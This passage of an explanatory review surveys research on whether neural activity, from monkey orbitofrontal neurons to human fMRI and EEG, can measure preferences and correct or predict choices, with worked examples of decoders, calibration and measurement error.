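probability of choosing B = Φ(a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The monkey is indifferent where the expression in brackets equals zero, which gives ρ = exp(−a₀/a₁). The steepness a₁ shows how consistently it chooses. A monkey with ρ = 3 and a steepness of 4 would take four drops of B over one of A about 88 per cent of the time, and two drops of B about 5 per cent of the time. With a steepness of 2, the figures would be 72 and 21 per cent.

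Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, used choices between juices to interpret the firing of OFC neurons. Some neurons encoded the value of a juice on offer and others the value of the juice the monkey chose, regardless of where the juices appeared or how the monkey had to move. To classify a neuron, researchers in this field compare its firing rate with several candidate quantities and see which one explains it best. Later work by Padoa-Schioppa's group sorts the cells into three types and gives each a role in the decision:

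| Cell type | Firing changes with | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|
| Offer value | The value of one particular juice on offer | Input to the decision |
| Chosen juice | Which juice the monkey chooses | Growing commitment to one option |
| Chosen value | The value of whichever juice it chooses | Values as they emerge during the comparison |

Researchers can also estimate ρ from a single chosen value cell. They measure how much its firing rate changes with each extra drop of A when the monkey chooses A, and with each extra drop of B when it chooses B. If a drop of A adds six spikes per second and a drop of B adds two, the neuronal relative value is 6/2 = 3. This is less circular than training a decoder on choices, because the ratio comes from firing rates and quantities of juice. The method still depends partly on choices, because researchers use values inferred from them to identify chosen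 value cells. In ordinary conditions, neuronal and choice-based estimates of ρ are statistically indistinguishable.

Some value cells fire less as value rises. A cell whose firing rate fell by six spikes per second for each added drop of A and by two for each drop of B would also give a ratio of 3, so researchers have to use the monkey's choices to determine whether the cell's firing rises or falls with value.

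### Neurons that follow indifference curves

Most real options combine several things a person cares about, such as the taste, price and convenience of a meal. Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2019), in *Orbitofrontal signals for two-component choice options comply with indifference curves*, tested whether single neurons combine such components in the same way as choices do. Two monkeys chose between bundles of two juices. In one test, an animal was indifferent between 0.8 ml of blackcurrant juice alone and a mixture of 0.3 ml of blackcurrant and 0.3 ml of grape, so it was willing to give up 0.5 ml of blackcurrant for 0.3 ml of grape. An *indifference curve* is a line through all the bundles that the monkey likes equally well.

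If a neuron encodes the value of a bundle, its firing should stay the same along an indifference curve and change from one curve to the next, even when the better bundle contains less of one juice. Of 391 neurons that responded during choices between two bundles, 152 (39 per cent) met these conditions. Firing rose with preference in 107 of them and fell in 45. Another 57 neurons changed their firing along the curves as well as between them, so they did not track preference alone.

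The researchers also tested bundles they had not used to draw the neuronal curves. Over 90 per cent of 585 responses to these bundles fell within the curves' confidence limits. A decoder could tell bundles on different curves apart with more than 80 per cent accuracy, but did no better than chance with bundles on the same curve. If the neurons had responded to the taste or appearance of one juice, the decoder could have told bundles on the same curve apart too.

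Individual neurons gave rough estimates of the exchange rate between juices. These estimates correlated at only about 0.4 with the rates estimated from choices, although the averages agreed well. A usable measurement would therefore need many neurons.

The study provides good evidence that some OFC neurons track the same preferences that choices reveal. But if the neurons and choices always agreed, recording the neurons might make a preference model more precise but would add nothing else. The recordings could correct mistaken choices only if the neurons kept tracking value when the monkeys chose wrongly.

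### Locating the source of a bias

Shi, Ballesta and colleagues (2022), in *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices*, looked for such a case. Two monkeys took part in 241 sessions, averaging 589 trials each. Each offer appeared on a screen as coloured squares, with the colour showing the type of juice and the number of squares showing the amount. The two offers appeared together in the simultaneous task and one after the other in the sequential task, for half a second each with a half-second gap between them. After another wait, two coloured targets appeared that didn't show the amounts, and the monkey looked at the one it wanted. The researchers mixed the two tasks at random, so changes in thirst would have affected both equally.

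The monkeys chose less consistently in the sequential task. They also favoured whichever juice came second, which Shi and colleagues call the *order bias*. And they favoured juice A more than in the simultaneous task, especially when its relative value was high (the *preference bias*).

Choices alone cannot show whether these biases are mistakes. Suppose ρ is 3 in the simultaneous task and 3.5 in the sequential task, and the monkey has to choose between 4 drops of A and 13 drops of B. In the sequential task, it will usually take A. If A is worth more to the monkey in that task, the 4 drops are worth 14 drops of B, and it has chosen well. If A is worth the same as in the simultaneous task, the 4 drops are worth only 12 drops of B, and the monkey has lost the equivalent of one drop of B. A preference model based on the sequential choices would be accurate in the first case and systematically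 wrong in the second.

Shi and colleagues used their three types of cell to work out when a bias arises. If it arises when the monkey values the offers, it should appear in the offer value cells. If it arises during the comparison, it should appear in the chosen juice and chosen value cells but not in the offer value cells. A bias that appears in neither the offer value nor the chosen value cells would arise later.

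**Lower consistency.** Offer value cells had a narrower range of firing in the sequential task, which makes differences in value harder to tell from noise. The evidence for the narrower range was mixed, with p = 0.06 on one test and p = 0.02 on another. Across 109 cells, larger drops in firing range went with larger drops in consistency, with correlations of 0.2 to 0.3 depending on the method. The researchers concluded that at least part of the drop in consistency arose at the valuation stage.

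**Order bias.** Across 128 offer value cells, firing did not depend systematically on whether a juice came first or second. From each of 96 chosen value cells, the researchers estimated relative value separately for the two orders, and the difference between these estimates was larger in sessions with a stronger order bias. When the other juice came first, chosen juice cells fired less just before their own juice appeared, and the reduction was greater if the first offer was more valuable. The researchers interpret this as an early advantage for the first offer in the comparison. In sessions where the effect was weaker, the bias towards the second offer was stronger.

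The researchers found no sign of the preference bias in the offer value cells. They then used 52 chosen value cells to measure the relative value of the juices during the sequential task, and compared it with the monkeys' choices in both tasks. It matched the choices in the simultaneous task, with a fitted line indistinguishable from perfect agreement. It did not match the choices in the sequential task itself, where the slope was significantly below 1 (p = 0.02). Apparently, the neurons encoded the same relative value in both tasks, and something else shifted the choices in the sequential task towards juice A.

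Shi and colleagues suggest that the shift came from the monkeys reconsidering their choice. The amounts were no longer on the screen when the targets appeared, so a monkey that had not settled on a choice, or had forgotten it, may have fallen back on the juice it generally preferred. Consistent with this, the bias was stronger when the firing of chosen juice cells around the second offer predicted the final choice less well. On this account, the preference bias and the order bias are both mistakes that reduce the value the monkey gets.

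An earlier study of the same kind of task, *Neuronal origins of choice variability in economic decisions* (Padoa-Schioppa, 2013), found that monkeys tended to repeat their previous choice, but that fluctuations in the activity of offer value cells did not explain decisions between nearly equal options. According to Shi and colleagues, the tendency to repeat was related instead to the activity of chosen juice cells before the offers appeared. If that is right, one simple kind of habit affects choices without changing the value signal.

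### How much the monkey results support

This is the most direct evidence that neural measurement could correct errors in choices, but the statistical support for the key comparison is modest. It relies on 52 of the 174 chosen value cells, because the others did not respond clearly enough to both juices in both positions. A p-value of 0.02 is not very strong evidence in a paper that tests so many relationships. The slope differed significantly from 1 in one comparison but not in the other, which does not show that the two slopes differ from each other. Random error in the choice-based estimates would also flatten the line, and the monkeys' choices were noisier in the sequential task, although the researchers compensated in most sessions by running more sequential trials.

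The evidence about the order bias is weaker. The bias had a correlation of 0.2 to 0.3 with the chosen value cells, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation, and of 0.1 with the head start in the chosen juice cells, which accounts for about one per cent. The monkeys consistently favoured the second offer, but the neuronal difference between the two orders was close to zero on average, which Shi and colleagues say they cannot clearly explain. The cells therefore reflected some of the variation in the bias between sessions, but not the monkeys' overall preference for the second offer. The paper also defines this neuronal difference in one direction in the main text and in the opposite direction in a figure legend.

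All these conclusions depend on the proposed roles of the three cell types. If offer value cells were not the input to the decision, finding no bias in them would be only weak evidence that the monkey's valuation had not changed. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the link between cell types and stages of the decision needs further confirmation.

Even if the model is right, researchers could have obtained the same estimate of ρ from behaviour alone, by offering the juices together. The recordings only added a reason to trust the simultaneous choices over the sequential ones. This might be more useful where no obviously better way of asking exists, but then there would also be no second set of choices to check the neural data against.

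### Stimulating and silencing the cortex

Recordings show only that firing and choices vary together. To test whether OFC activity influences choices, Ballesta, Shi and colleagues (2020) passed electric current through electrodes in the OFC while monkeys considered offers of juice. The current changed the monkeys' choices, and *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* concludes that the values encoded there help cause choices. *New Insight Into How Brain Neurons Influence Choices* (Neuroscience News) describes the current as low and the procedure as painless.

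In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) later found that weak stimulation of the OFC could disrupt the comparison of values without altering the values of the offers. This supports the distinction between valuation and comparison that Shi and colleagues rely on. However, an electrode stimulates whatever cells surround its tip, so the result does not confirm the role of each cell type. The same laboratory also produced the stimulation studies and the model of the circuit.

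Experiments that silence the OFC have given conflicting results. In *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020) used light to switch off the lateral orbital area, part of the mouse OFC, while mice chose between juices. The animals became less consistent, and the relative value of the juices changed erratically. But *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018), another rodent study, found that silencing a neighbouring part of the OFC did not affect choices. The results may differ because of the part of the cortex, the species or the task.

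Miller and colleagues raise another possibility in *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice*. They silenced the OFC of rats at different moments in a two-stage task. Silencing it during the initial choice had no effect, but silencing it later in the trial impaired the rats' learning from the outcome. A signal used for learning could still be a good record of what an outcome was worth, but it would not be the input to the choice, as the offer value cells are in Shi and colleagues' analysis.

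Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, point out that animals do not need the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) for simple choices between things whose value they have already experienced. They favour the view that the region represents what leads to what in a task, and that value is one of the things it helps to predict. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* (2023) notes that other brain regions also carry value signals and influence choices. Animals may therefore be able to choose without the OFC even if it normally contributes, which makes the silencing experiments hard to interpret.

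### When the signal depends on the other options

A preference model has to compare options that a person never sees side by side, such as a holiday offered in March and a course offered in June. That is difficult if a neuron's response to an option depends on what else is available.

In medial OFC, it does. Yamada, Louie and colleagues (2018), in *Free choice shapes normalized value signals in medial orbitofrontal cortex*, recorded 101 neurons while two monkeys chose between a certain amount of water and a 50 per cent chance of another amount. When the animals first saw the options, 28 per cent of the neurons responded to both, with firing that rose with the value of one option and fell with the value of the other. The best description of this relative coding was *divisive normalisation*, in which the response to an option is divided by a quantity that includes the value of all the options:

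R = R_max × (β + EV₁) / (σ + EV₁ + EV₂)

EV₁ and EV₂ are the expected amounts of water from the two options, and R_max, β and σ describe the neuron. Typical estimates were roughly 20 spikes per second for R_max, 80 microlitres for β and 90 microlitres for σ. With these values, the neuron would fire 14.8 spikes per second for an option worth 120 microlitres if the alternative is worth 60, but 8.9 if the alternative is worth 240. For a worthless option paired with the 60-microlitre alternative, it would fire 10.7. A decoder calibrated on choices with the 60-microlitre alternative and applied to choices with the 240-microlitre one would therefore rate the 120-microlitre option below a worthless one.

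Researchers can undo the division if they know the formula and the value of the alternative. In this experiment they knew both because they had set the amounts of water. For a person considering two jobs, the value of the alternative is one of the things researchers are trying to measure.

Yamada and colleagues also included trials in which a coloured signal indicated which option the monkey had to choose. The screen showed the same pie charts of possible rewards, but the neurons responded less to them. The average effect of the risky option's value on firing fell from 0.031 to 0.017, and that of the safe option's value from 0.042 to 0.027. A value signal measured while someone has no choice may therefore be weaker than one measured during a decision. This does not seem to apply to the whole OFC. Yamada and colleagues note that neurons in the lateral part show relative value signals even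 in tasks without choices, and Pastor-Bernier and colleagues found preference coding in 139 of 325 neurons when the only alternative was an empty bundle.

*Range adaptation* is a related problem. Offer value cells adjust their sensitivity to the range of values available, so the same increase in value has a smaller effect on firing when the range is wide. An offer of two drops of juice A might move a fully adapted cell halfway through its range of firing when the largest offer is four drops, but only a quarter of the way when the largest is eight. A researcher who compared the raw responses would wrongly conclude that the juice had lost half its value.

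*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* (2017) found that changing the range of offers did not change monkeys' preferences, although uncorrected neuronal adaptation to the range would have biased their choices. The brain must therefore correct for adaptation somewhere in the decision circuit. A researcher who infers preferences from offer value cells has to make a similar correction, which requires knowing the range to which each cell has adapted. The ratio of two juices' values inferred from a single chosen value cell should be less vulnerable, because any change in the cell's sensitivity would affect both juices and cancel out. But that only helps with goods that the animal encounters in the same session.

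Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in work reported by Neuroscience News, found that neurons encoding particular juices "remap" when the context changes and come to encode the goods available in the new context. Neurons that supported the same decision before the change still did so afterwards, so the circuit keeps its organisation. But a decoder trained on the old goods would have to learn which new good each neuron represented.

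Other results suggest that the signals are more stable. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2007), in *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex is invariant*, reported that the coding of a juice's value did not depend on which other juice the monkey could choose. In the experiment with bundles, 51 of the 152 preference-coding neurons encoded the value of the chosen bundle whatever the alternative was, and only 18 encoded it relative to the alternative. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues also added a third bundle to some choices. Of 56 neurons tested, 30 responded most strongly to the preferred bundle both with and without the extra option, and in 16 of those, the response to the preferred bundle did not change significantly. Such cells would be the most useful for comparing options across contexts, if researchers could find them reliably. But these tests changed only the alternatives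 within a session, which is a much smaller change than moving from a laboratory to a shop.

### The case against values in the brain

In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) question whether there is a value to measure, meaning a single number for an item's worth on a scale that applies to every kind of good. They accept that the brain can compute such numbers when it needs to, but doubt that it normally chooses this way. For example, someone looking for a flat might compare rents first and consider size only if the rents are similar. An economist could fit a utility function to those choices even though the person never gave any flat an overall score.

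Hayden and Niv have several objections to the neural evidence. In an early study by Tremblay and Schultz (1999), neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex responded weakly to a reward when the alternative was better and strongly to the same reward when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv argue that such a signal looks like the result of a comparison, and so cannot be the value that went into it. *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making* (Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues, 2019) similarly found that many neurons encoded the difference in value between two options once the monkey had seen the second one.

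Hayden and Niv also suggest that some apparent value cells may encode the identity of the options. Many experiments use only a few rewards, and most OFC neurons show no relationship with value. If a neuron responded to three rewards with three arbitrary firing rates, the rates would have a one in three chance of rising or falling steadily with value. This explanation fits the experiment with bundles less well, because Pastor-Bernier and colleagues tested each neuron with at least nine bundles, and an average of 15, and found similar firing for different bundles that the monkey liked equally. A neuron that encoded identity should have distinguished between them.

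Hayden and Niv propose a stricter test, which is to check whether neural values add up. Two offers of 0.05 ml of juice, shown together for the first time, should produce the same pattern of activity as one offer of 0.10 ml. They knew of no experiment that had done this. The indifference curves come fairly close, since they show that neural activity reflects the combined amounts of two juices in the same way as the monkey's choices. But they establish only that the activity ranks bundles correctly, which is not enough to show a common scale of value.

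Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain often learns directly which actions to take, instead of calculating the value of each option. In one standard algorithm, an *actor* becomes more likely to repeat actions that turn out better than expected and less likely to repeat those that turn out worse. If four actions earn 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor's final weights might be 0, 0, 1 and 0. This policy is optimal, but the weights do not show that two drops are better than one, or that the last two actions are equally good. A researcher who recorded these weights would learn which action the animal tends to take, but could have learned that from its choices.

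Some human behaviour fits this account. Hayden and Niv describe an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues (2015) in which people learned which of two options won more often and, separately, which of two others lost less often. When later asked to choose between the worse winning option and the better losing option, they tended to pick the losing one. They seem to have remembered that it was the right choice in its original pair instead of remembering its value.

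Reviewers have not settled the matter. Pessiglione and Daunizeau (2021), in *Bridging across functional models*, describe the OFC as a network that makes values. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) accepts that activity in the vmPFC, OFC and striatum appears to track the subjective value of rewards as different as money and smells, but questions whether this activity amounts to a common currency. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) reviews the value theory as one of several competing accounts of the OFC.

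The disagreement matters most for interpreting cases where neurons and choices diverge. Hayden and Niv say that to identify value neurons, researchers would have to find cells that keep following value when choices depart from it. But researchers infer value from choices, so they have no independent standard for telling when the two differ. Shi and colleagues, writing a year later, claim that neurons can provide that standard, because cells that reliably match choices in ordinary conditions can serve as a separate measure in unusual ones. In the preference bias they describe, choices shift while the neuronal values stay the same, which is the pattern Hayden and Niv asked for.

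Experimenters can make people prefer an item by repeatedly directing their attention to it, which should not change what the item is worth. Hayden and Niv report that activity in value-related regions, including the OFC, changes along with those preferences. If Shi and colleagues are right, a brain measure would have corrected the monkeys' second thoughts about juice. However, it would have reproduced the effect of this attention training.

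## Predicting one person's choices from brain scans

Most studies of value in healthy people use fMRI instead of electrodes. A volunteer can look at a hundred products in about an hour and then make real choices between them. Scans would be most useful to economists where there are no choices to observe, as with a new product that has no sales record or a pristine coastline that nobody buys or sells. Economists often use surveys in such cases, but Smith, Bernheim and colleagues (2013), in *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices*, point out that people who answer hypothetical questions tend to overstate what they would pay and to favour options that seem virtuous.

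Their alternative is to record how a person's brain responds to options when the person isn't choosing, learn how those responses relate to real choices, and use that relationship to predict unobserved choices. They count an accurate prediction of what someone would choose as revealing that person's preference.

Smith and colleagues often heard the objection that nobody can check forecasts of choices that will never take place. They reply that economists routinely extrapolate beyond their data, and that a relationship that has held for many kinds of choice deserves some trust when applied to a new one. That is reasonable, but their own experiment covered only choices about snacks.

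### A test with snacks

The experiment, which Smith and colleagues published in its final form in 2014, began with 35 people who had eaten nothing for four hours. In the scanner, each person saw pictures of 100 snacks. Each picture appeared three times, for 2.75 seconds each time. The participants knew they would have to eat at least three spoonfuls of one of the snacks afterwards, which gave them a reason to care about the pictures. They did not know they would be choosing between the snacks. Eight people moved their heads by more than two millimetres, which spoils the images, so the analysis covers the other 27.

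Outside the scanner, the participants chose between pairs of the snacks, with a chance of receiving one of their choices. They then rated how much they liked each snack on a scale from −3 to 3.

The first ten participants chose from 200 pairs in which the same snacks kept reappearing. The decoders predicted well over 80 per cent of their choices, but Smith and colleagues thought this was too good to be true. If someone picked crisps over raisins and raisins over pretzels, then among about 45,000 locations in the brain, there will probably be one that happened to be active only when crisps were on the screen, and others that were active only for raisins or pretzels. By giving these locations suitable weights, a decoder can predict that crisps will beat pretzels without using any signal of value. Hayden and Niv raise a similar worry about neurons that encode the identity of a reward. To avoid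 this problem, Smith and colleagues gave the remaining 17 participants 50 choices with each snack in only one pair, and used only these 17 for the predictions for individuals.

For each pair, the researchers labelled one snack the target. They calculated D, the list of differences between the brain's responses to the target and to the other snack, with one entry for each voxel (a cube of brain tissue three millimetres across). The decoder was

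probability of choosing the target = 1 / (1 + e^−(γ₀ + γ·D))

where γ contains a weight for every voxel. This is the formula that developers commonly use in RLHF, with a weighted sum of brain activity in place of the difference in reward.

With 45,000 weights and only 48 choices to fit them to, a decoder could match the data perfectly and be useless for new choices. The researchers therefore kept the one per cent of voxels that best separated chosen from rejected snacks. They then fitted the weights with a method called LASSO, which maximises

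fit to the choices − λ × (sum of the absolute sizes of the weights)

The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, leaving about 21 voxels on average. The researchers fitted each decoder to 48 of a person's choices, used it to predict the other two, and repeated this until they had predicted all 50. They also selected the voxels and λ without using the two choices to be predicted.

### How far to trust the predictions

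The decoders predicted 61.3 per cent of choices correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 44 to 76 per cent.

Smith and colleagues also examined two properties of the probabilities behind the predictions that a success rate does not measure. A decoder has good *calibration* if, for example, the things it gives a 70 per cent probability happen about 70 per cent of the time. It has high *resolution* if its probabilities are close to 0 or 100 per cent. Tossing a coin gives perfect calibration and no resolution. Poor calibration can be expensive. If each of 1,000 shoppers has a 60 per cent chance of buying a product, a shop will sell about 600, but a decoder that gave each shopper a 90 per cent chance would lead it to order 900.

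The table compares the decoders' actual success rates with the rates they should have achieved if their probabilities had been correct. The last two rows are for group averages, explained below.

| Prediction | Expected success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Choices of nine participants whose decoders beat chance | 72.9% | 68.2% |
| Choices of the other eight participants | 72.6% | 53.5% |
| Average ratings of new snacks by the same group | 79% | 73% |
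| Average ratings of new snacks by a different group | 79.7% | 60.3% |

For the nine participants, the decoders were fairly well calibrated. When a decoder's predicted probability rose by ten percentage points, the actual frequency rose by about eight. In the most confident fifth of predictions, the average probability was 92.7 per cent and the success rate was 84.4 per cent. For the other eight participants, the decoders' success rates did not differ significantly from chance, and their confident predictions were no more accurate than their less confident ones.

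The 68.2 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers grouped participants by their decoding scores. Suppose the decoders had a true success rate of 61.3 per cent for everyone. With only 50 choices each, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about seven points, so the best nine would average about 66 per cent and the worst eight about 56 per cent. The calibration results are better evidence that the two groups really differed, because dividing people by overall score would not normally produce a link between confidence and accuracy in only one group.

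Anyone using such a decoder would need to know in advance whether it would work for a particular person. Smith and colleagues found that the decoder's success rate was not related to how quickly participants responded to occasional questions during the scan, how much their ratings varied or how much they moved their heads.

Accuracy fell when the researchers used only activity from the ventral striatum and vmPFC, the regions most often linked with value, partly because fMRI signals there are noisy. Smith and colleagues note that attention and arousal also tend to rise with value, so activity related to them can improve predictions. Relying on that activity makes the decoder a doubtful measure of value, however, because a bright wrapper might raise the estimate by attracting attention without making the person want the snack more. With an alternative fitting method, which keeps clusters of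 neighbouring voxels, much of the predictive activity did lie in regions associated with choice and value, including the ventral striatum, the OFC and the insula.

### Predictions for groups and for new people

Economists usually care more about average demand than about one person's choices. Since each participant had chosen from different pairs, Smith and colleagues could not predict what share of the group would choose a given option. Instead, they predicted the group's average liking ratings from the brain responses to each snack, averaged across all 27 participants. They fitted the decoder to 98 snacks and predicted whether each of the other two would be rated above or below the median.

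These predictions were right 73 per cent of the time, even though the group included the people whose own choices the decoders could not predict. Averaging over people reduces the random error in both the scans and the ratings. Keeping 0.5 per cent of voxels instead of one per cent would have raised accuracy to 77 per cent, but the researchers used the same cut-off throughout to avoid picking their best results. Their predictions of the average ratings accounted for 20 per cent of the variation between snacks.

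A decoder would be much more convenient if researchers could fit it once and use it on anyone. To test this, Smith and colleagues fitted decoders to 14 participants and applied them to new snacks viewed by the other 13, repeating this for 200 random splits of the group. The success rate fell to 60.3 per cent, although the decoders' own probabilities implied almost 80 per cent. The predicted ratings explained only about nine per cent of the variation. The relationship between brain activity and liking therefore carries over to new people to some extent, but a company that relied on the decoders' probabilities would be badly overconfident.

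### Whether the scans add anything to asking

Smith and colleagues did not test whether brain scans improve on people's own reports, leaving that question for later work. They thought an improvement was plausible, citing research suggesting that automatic processes influence people's choices without their awareness. A scan might detect such a process when a questionnaire does not.

In Smith and colleagues' data, the snack that a participant rated higher was also the one they had chosen in 85 to 90 per cent of pairs. This is not a fair comparison with the scans, because people gave the ratings after choosing and may have adjusted them to justify their choices. To compare the two fairly, researchers would have to collect the ratings first, then predict new choices from the ratings alone and from the ratings and scans together. If adding the scans did not improve the predictions, the cost of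 a scanner would be hard to justify. Response times and pupil size are cheaper substitutes for fMRI, though Smith and colleagues suggest combining them with it.

### Brain activity recorded before the choice

Several other experiments have recorded the brain before people knew what they would have to choose, or while they were thinking about something else. *Choice from Non-Choice* (Levy, Lazzaro and colleagues, 2011) is the closest to the snack experiment. Participants first decided whether to play lotteries, which showed where in each person's striatum and medial prefrontal cortex activity followed value. They then viewed DVDs, CDs, stationery and lotteries in the scanner, and later chose between every pair. Activity in those regions during viewing predicted their choices.

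The lotteries determined which regions to use, so the selection did not depend on choices between the DVDs or CDs. This partly avoids the circularity of training a decoder on the same kind of choice it is supposed to improve on. However, Smith and colleagues point out that participants also had to make a purchase decision about the same goods every few trials, so they may have treated the whole session as shopping. Smith and colleagues achieved a modestly higher overall success rate, even though they predicted choices between items their decoder had never encountered.

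Brain activity may predict people's choices even when they are not paying attention to the products. In *Neural responses to unattended products predict later consumer choices*, Tusche, Bode and Haynes (2010) showed pictures of cars to two groups. One group rated how attractive the cars were, while the other did a distracting task. Activity in the insula and medial prefrontal cortex predicted later choices equally well in both groups. The choices were hypothetical, so the result does not show that this activity would predict who actually buys a car. It does suggest that useful signals can arise without a decision, although Yamada and colleagues found weaker value signals in monkeys when the animals had no choice.

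Smith and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Lebreton and colleagues (2009), who asked people to judge the age of faces, houses and paintings. Activity in the vmPFC and ventral striatum during these judgments correlated with how much participants said, in a separate task, that they liked the images. Participants in that experiment chose which image was more pleasant, not which of two goods to take home.

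*Appearance Matters* (Van der Laan, De Ridder and colleagues, 2012) found that the striatum responded more strongly to food packages that people preferred. But the best predictions of their choices, with an accuracy of up to 61.2 per cent, came from a region of the frontal lobe and another involved in vision. That figure probably overstates the accuracy slightly, because it is the best result from several regions. The visual region might distinguish two packages by their colours or patterns, which could predict choices in the experiment without measuring value in a way that works for other goods.

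| Experiment | What people did in the scanner | What the researchers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Lebreton and colleagues | Judged the age of images | Liking and choices of the more pleasant image |
| Tusche and colleagues | Rated cars or did a distracting task | Hypothetical choices of cars |
| Levy and colleagues | Viewed goods, with occasional purchase decisions | Real choices between the same goods |
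| Van der Laan and colleagues | Viewed food packages | Choices based on the packages |
| Smith and colleagues | Viewed snacks, unaware of the coming choices | Real choices between snacks not used for fitting |

### Separating noisy choices from noisy scans

A prediction can be wrong because the scan measured brain activity inaccurately or because the person chose inconsistently. Someone who slightly prefers crisps to raisins will still sometimes pick raisins. Economists describe this inconsistency with a *random utility model*, which adds a random amount to the value of each option and assumes that people choose the option with the higher total. Economists normally can't observe these values, so they estimate them from choices. In *Neural Random Utility*, Webb, Levy and colleagues (2019) instead relate choices to measured brain activity. They applied their model to the data from the passive-viewing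 experiment with DVDs and CDs, and used it to estimate the measurement error.

A simplified version shows why this error has to be part of the model. Let d be the difference in value between two snacks, and suppose that the scan measures m = d + e, where e is random error. If d and e are normally distributed around zero with variances s² and t², the best estimate of d is

estimated d = m × s² / (s² + t²)

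A noisier scan has a larger t², which moves the estimate closer to zero. Researchers who ignored the error would find only a weak link between brain activity and choices, and might conclude that people choose almost at random.

The same model shows how good a scan needs to be. Assume that people always choose the snack they value more, and that the researcher predicts they will choose the one with the stronger signal. Then

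accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√(s² / (s² + t²))) / π

An accuracy of 61.3 per cent, as in the snack experiment, would mean the error variance was about seven times the variance in value. To reach 80 per cent, the researchers would have to reduce the error variance by a factor of about 14. If all the error came from random variation between viewings, they could do this by showing each snack about 41 times instead of three, which would take over 12 hours in the scanner. But part of the error must come from fitting the decoder to only 48 choices, and longer scans would not remove that part.

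Suppose that a simple rating, collected before the choice, already predicts 80 per cent of choices. Adding a scan that is 61.3 per cent accurate and has independent random error would raise accuracy only to about 80.5 per cent. A scan this noisy could make a larger difference only if it helped to correct a bias in the ratings, such as people's tendency to give answers that sound healthy.

Past choices are an even harder baseline to beat. In the data Webb and colleagues used, participants chose twice from each of the 190 possible pairs of 20 items. Each item therefore appeared in 38 choices per person, enough for an economist to estimate its value quite well without brain data. Neural measurements have more room to improve predictions when someone has made few relevant choices. Researchers could test this by predicting held-out choices with and without the neural measurements, and seeing how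 the difference changes as the number of earlier choices grows.

### Options with several parts

A useful preference model should predict choices between combinations of things, such as meals or holidays. *Single-Dimensional Human Brain Signals for Two-Dimensional Economic Choice Options* (Seak, Volkmann and colleagues, 2021) looked for a human counterpart of the monkey neurons that follow indifference curves. The researchers offered 24 people bundles of two milkshakes, one of cream and whole milk without sugar and the other of skimmed milk with sugar. Before the scan, each person made 504 choices between bundles. From these, the researchers drew three indifference curves per person, each through five bundles the person liked equally.

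In the striatum, the midbrain and part of the OFC, fMRI responses changed steadily from one curve to the next but stayed similar along each curve. If someone was equally happy with a lot of the fatty milkshake and a little of the sugary one as with the reverse, their responses to the two combinations were similar. This suggests that fMRI can detect the same kind of combined value that electrodes detect in monkeys. As in the monkey study, the researchers checked the brain activity against choices, so the result cannot show that a scan is more accurate than choices.

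Cross, Webb and O’Doherty (2025), in *Is the whole the sum of its parts?*, tested whether a decoder that has only encountered single items can estimate the value of a bundle. They asked 14 people to bid up to $20 for foods, other consumer goods and pairs of these items, with the usual incentives for honest bidding. On average, in dollars,

bid for a bundle = 0.83 + 0.73 × bid for the first item + 0.73 × bid for the second

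Two items worth $4 each were therefore worth about $6.67 together. The discount was larger for two of the same item, as expected if people want a second bag of crisps less than they want the first.

Each participant then spent three days in the scanner, making over 900 choices between an item or bundle and a fixed amount of money. Decoders fitted to brain activity for single items predicted the values of bundles in several prefrontal regions, including the vmPFC and OFC. In five other prefrontal regions, decoders worked in both directions, so those fitted to bundles also predicted the values of single items. Predicting bundle values from single items would be useful in practice, because a company could scan people's responses to ten products and estimate the appeal of all 45 possible pairs.

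However, the vmPFC appeared to adjust its scale to the type of option. Its activity matched value better when Cross and colleagues measured bundles relative to other bundles and items relative to other items than when they used dollars. The average bid was $3.34 for a single food (standard deviation $3.30) and $5.96 for a food bundle (standard deviation $4.44). On a fully relative scale, a $4 food would produce a slightly above-average signal, while a $4 bundle would produce a signal 0.44 standard deviations below average. A decoder calibrated in dollars on single foods would then estimate the bundle's value at about $1.88.

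This is consistent with the successful predictions, because the researchers scored their decoders by the correlation between predicted and actual values, which stays the same if every prediction is too low by the same amount or the same proportion. The decoders could therefore rank bundles correctly while getting their prices wrong, which would matter to anyone comparing a bundle with a single item. The monkey experiments on range adaptation raised the same difficulty, but here single items and bundles appeared in random order, so the adjustment must have happened from one trial to the next. To correct for it, researchers would need to know which options a person's brain treats as belonging together, which is much harder to work out when the person is walking round a shop than in an experiment the researchers designed.

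### Predicting taste in faces with EEG

A team from the universities of Copenhagen and Helsinki used EEG to predict which faces people would find attractive. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Computers can now predict our preferences directly from our brain*, participants looked through a large number of faces for those they found attractive while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The researchers trained a machine-learning model to distinguish the responses to attractive and unattractive faces.

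They then added *collaborative filtering*, which streaming services use to recommend films. If Anna and Ben have liked most of the same films, the service recommends to Anna a film that Ben has just enjoyed. The researchers used brain responses instead of ratings. If someone's brain had responded to earlier faces in the same way as Ben's, that person would probably like another face that Ben's brain had responded to favourably. The system can therefore predict a person's reaction to a face they have not yet seen, whereas the snack decoders needed a scan of the person viewing each snack.

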